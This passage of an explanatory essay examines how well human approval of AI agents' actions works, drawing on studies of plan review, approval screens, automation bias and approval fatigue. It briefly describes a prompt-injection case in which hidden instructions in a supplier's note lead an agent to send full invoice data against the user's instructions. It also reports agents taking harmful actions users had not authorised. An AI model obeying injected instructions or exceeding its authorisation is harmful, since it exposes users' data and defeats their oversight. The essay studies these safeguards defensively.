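Between 81% and 97% of participants who could not edit the plans trusted each sound plan, and between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. People were willing to delegate tasks, but the plans hardly helped them decide which ones.

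Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and on average it made the plans slightly worse. People sometimes spoiled sound plans. But they improved one flawed plan, which put two currency trades into a single step although the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody completed both trades with the original plan, while 10–13% of people did after they had the chance to edit it. The tutorial had explained the rule about steps, but a newcomer could easily miss such a flaw, so the results may partly reflect an awkward design.

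Even someone who judged every plan perfectly could not have predicted the outcomes. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When it carried out the original plan unsupervised, it succeeded only 6% of the time. One of the flawed plans, for paying off a credit card, led to the right result 78% of the time. The agent used an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a plan written before the agent sees the available itineraries still can't show which one it will pick.

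### The same facts on two approval screens

A log can show what an agent has done, but the important facts may be many steps apart. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user sees nothing wrong unless she knows how the agent made the file.

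Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens with 80 people, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third and fourth also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done. The third listed the events in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts but linked the relevant events and described their combined effect, for example that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", without indicating whether this broke the user's instructions.

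People approved fewer harmful requests when the screen stated the combined effect than when it listed events by time, though this difference could have been due to chance. They approved legitimate requests about equally often with both screens, and decided somewhat faster when shown the combined effect. Most of the improvement over the briefest screen came from giving people the facts in any form. Organising the facts showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one sentence can't convey the whole chain.

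The results suggest that a good log can help people refuse the actions they should without refusing everything. But the participants were unpaid volunteers who knew they were reviewing an agent's requests, and harmful requests would normally be much rarer. A clearer log may also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a design that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

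People shown a statement of the combined effect may also stop looking at the events behind it, which is a form of automation bias. Participants in the approval study saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to detect these effects, using 120 violations. It detected 107, flagged six as having too little evidence to judge, and missed seven, which a user who had learned to read only the statement would have no reason to stop.

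## What human approval achieves in practice

Approval prevents harm only if the person refuses the harmful action, and for that she needs several things at once:

- *Information*: the request has to show what is wrong. In the earlier example of the auditor, an approved recipient and a harmless file name hid the fact that the file held full invoice data.
- *Attention*: she has to read the request.
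- *Competence*: she has to be able to tell a bad request from a good one.
- *Time*: she has to be able to finish checking before she must answer. Cigna's doctors reportedly had 1.2 seconds per claim.
- *Power to refuse*: her refusal has to stop the action, and she must be free to give it. A doctor whose employer sets a target for refusing care may not be.

If each of these five conditions held for 80% of harmful requests, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about a third of the requests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Laws that require human review mostly address the reviewer's competence and power to refuse. Attention is harder to require, and most of the recent evidence is about it.

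### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting output that one's own check should have ruled out, takes two forms. A traveller makes an error of commission if she approves a flight to the wrong airport because the agent recommended it. She makes an error of omission if she never looks at the baggage rules because the agent didn't warn her about them.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

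In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%, but those trials include many in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

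Cadets also made better use of what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. The information made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who recognises the aircraft needs little advice, and five practice rounds are too few to adjust for skill precisely.

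People who approve an agent's actions may be more prone to automation bias than these figures suggest. Participants in the experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas a traveller asked to approve a flight booking usually hasn't chosen a flight herself. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same is true of AI agents, people will become worse at catching agents' mistakes as the agents become more reliable.

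### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's work on its coding agent, Claude Code, is the largest study of approval fatigue, the loss of attention over many requests in a row. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic built an automatic check to replace many of the agent's permission requests, partly because users were accepting 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

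A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 98. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they were willing to say no when they had something worth reading. But many of them probably wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

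To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

| Who checked the command | Share of dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
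| Testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Automatic check | 89% |

The automatic check stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped 143, but the check had missed only 6 of those, so using both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs. Some may have approved the command because they had nothing to lose, and they might look harder at a request that could delete their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, since those who approve requests without reading them reach their fiftieth request sooner.

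Anthropic published these results to defend a change that lets its own agent work longer without interruption. The study compares the automatic check with typical users, not with careful reviewers. The company's earlier, more cautious article reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic concluded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

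Data from real projects point in the same direction as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and because an AI model did the grading.

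Even if all these doubts are justified, and people are three times as vigilant with their own code as the testers were, they would still miss about six in ten dangerous commands.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to get rid of them. Besides the experienced users who turn on full automatic approval, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a request. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A user who writes such a rule to avoid repeatedly approving a harmless command may also let through a command she would have wanted to review.

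### Which actions designers reserve for approval

If people read approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, designers have to choose which actions should require approval. Most choose actions that are hard to undo, cost money or affect other people.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose developers label each kind of action in advance by whether it is irreversible. The agent must request approval before uploading a file, which is labeled as always irreversible, but it can scroll down a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button could be either, since one button opens a menu and another places an order, so a language model decides case by case whether the agent needs approval.

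Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the basket. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after they had asked for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, presumably so they could tell the agent what to do instead. Two preferred more approval requests than necessary, to be sure nothing important happened without them.

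AI companies' published rules use similar criteria. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires the company's agent to ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. The rule is easy to understand, and users know what to expect. However, it requires approval for a new entry in one's own calendar as well as for an email to a client, so it could produce many trivial requests.

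OpenAI gives its models more discretion. An earlier policy, in its *Operator system card*, sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, and required safeguards such as confirmation for payments, emails and deleting calendar events. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, the agent and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the agent may do, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The *Model Spec* warns against making the scope so narrow that people have to confirm trivial actions, because this could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

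*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how OpenAI lets users of its newer personal agents define what the agents may do on their own and add custom rules. It also describes a separate check before the agents act.

Designers can also avoid the need for some approvals by making actions easier to undo. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it proposes archiving them instead. If it archives the wrong email, the user can get it back.

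Whether a request is worthwhile depends on how likely the person is to notice a problem, as well as on the stakes:

*ask if chance the action is wrong × chance she notices × damage avoided > cost of interrupting her*

Suppose an agent asks the user to approve each payment, 2% of the payments are wrong, and each wrong one costs her $300. If she notices half of the wrong payments, each request saves her $3 on average, which is well worth a few seconds. If she notices only 5%, each request saves her 30 cents. A request to add something to a basket saves her almost nothing either way, and it may make her less attentive when the payment request arrives.

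The user may also leave harm to other people out of this calculation. A message that reveals a friend's illness to the wrong person harms the friend, who has no say in whether the agent sends it. The user may approve the message too readily because she wouldn't suffer the harm herself, so an approval request can be a weak safeguard for other people even when she reads it.

### When an agent should stop and ask

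Designers also have to decide when an agent should ask for approval. An agent that stops after every step wastes the user's time, but one that reports only at the end may have built an hour of work on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the best compromise between the two.

Researchers first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight were unhappy with confirming only at the end.

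Zhou and colleagues built a model of this process. Each step has a certain chance of being right, and every step after a wrong one also counts as wrong. Confirming takes time, and so do finding the mistake, correcting it and redoing the work. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that give the shortest expected total time.

The table below shows the trade-off for a 12-step task with at most one mistake. The times come from the researchers' simulation of image editing: the agent takes 10 seconds to do each step, and the user takes 10 seconds to confirm the work so far and 3 seconds to inspect each step when looking for a mistake. The table leaves out the time she needs to explain the correction.

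| Where the mistake is | Confirming only at the end | Confirming after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 249 seconds | 189 seconds |
| Step 11 | 193 seconds | 189 seconds |
| No mistake | 130 seconds | 150 seconds |

If the mistake is at step 3, a user who confirms only at the end has to wait while the agent redoes ten steps. If she confirms after step 4, it redoes only two. If the mistake is at step 11, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra confirmations take almost as much time as they save in searching for it.

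The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 264.7 seconds when people confirmed only at the end and 228.9 seconds, or 13.5% less, with the model's checkpoints. As in the table, the benefit depended on where the mistake was. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

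The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in this comparison contained a mistake. The researchers' accuracy estimates imply that an agent would complete about a third of such tasks without a mistake, and checkpoints would only add time to those. The researchers also modeled people as always finding the mistake, but the eight people in the earlier study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

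The model's recommended frequency of confirmation depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a 16-step task, the recommendation is to confirm after nearly every step if each step has a 70% chance of being right, but only at the end if the chance is 99%. A designer who cares only about time will therefore ask for confirmation less often as agents improve.

But time is a poor guide for actions the agent can't undo. If step 9 is a mistaken, non-refundable payment, a user who notices at step 12 has lost the money, however quickly the agent corrects its work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

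### Sixteen small approvals or one plan

Suppose an agent rebooks flights for 1,000 travellers, taking 16 steps for each. Its plan is flawed for 50 of them, for example because it uses an airport three hours from where the traveller needs to be. For another 50, the plan is fine but the agent makes a mistake carrying it out, such as selecting 9 July instead of 4 July, an error Zhou and colleagues saw a real agent make.

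The company could ask travellers to approve all 16 steps, only the plan, or the plan and then the payment. This example assumes that people who approve every step spend 10 seconds on each request and stop 14% of the mistakes, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. It also assumes that people notice half of flawed plans when they read one for 40 seconds, and that they catch 60% of the remaining mistakes when they spend 20 seconds checking the date, airport and price on a payment screen. The figures for the plan and the payment screen are guesses.

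| What travellers approve | Time per traveller | Flawed plans stopped (of 50) | Slips stopped (of 50) | All mistakes stopped (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 steps | 160 seconds | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| The plan | 40 seconds | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| The plan and the payment | 60 seconds | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Travellers who approve all 16 steps also see a request to pay, but it comes after many trivial requests. To do as well as travellers who approve only the plan and the payment, they would have to stop 70% of the mistakes while reading 16 requests each.

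The result for approving only the plan is much less certain. If travellers can't tell a flawed plan from a sound one, as the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment suggests, approving the plan stops no mistakes and is worse than approving every step. Approving both the plan and the payment would still stop 60 mistakes, all at the payment screen. The payment request therefore provides most of the protection, as long as people read it.

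The *Model Spec* has an example close to the second row. A user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a single proposal covering flights, a hotel and local transport, with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Once she agrees, the assistant can book everything. The budget limits how much she can lose but wouldn't stop the assistant from booking the wrong date for $900.

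### Other reasons to ask for approval

Despite this evidence, there is still a case for approval, because besides catching mistakes it lets people express preferences that no automatic check could identify. Most people who tried Magentic-UI edited its plans, usually to add their own preferences. An automatic check may detect a dangerous command, but it can't determine whether a traveller would pay $80 more to avoid leaving at five in the morning. That is a good reason to ask her about the flight, but not to ask her to approve every click needed to book it.

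Approval can also make people willing to use a system that they know is imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model when they could slightly adjust its forecasts, and that their forecasts became more accurate as a result.

Some users of Magentic-UI reacted similarly. One felt confident letting it run several tasks in the background because it seemed to have many safeguards. The same person noticed it looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

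Greater willingness to use the model helped the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments because the model forecast better than they did. The benefit is less certain with an agent that sends emails and spends money, because it can do new kinds of damage. Suppose the chance to approve actions leads someone to delegate twice as many tasks of equal risk. She would then have to stop half of the harmful actions to keep their number from rising. If she stops only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, she will suffer about 1.7 times as much harm as before (2 × 0.86). Approval will not have made her safer, though the extra tasks may be useful enough to make up for the added harm.

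The remaining defence of human approval is that it makes someone responsible. A record of who approved a payment does help a company find out what happened, but the person named may be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. Before holding that person responsible, an employer could plant a few harmless test requests that should be refused among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and count how many its staff refuse. If they refuse only one in twenty, the fault lies in how the employer organised the work.
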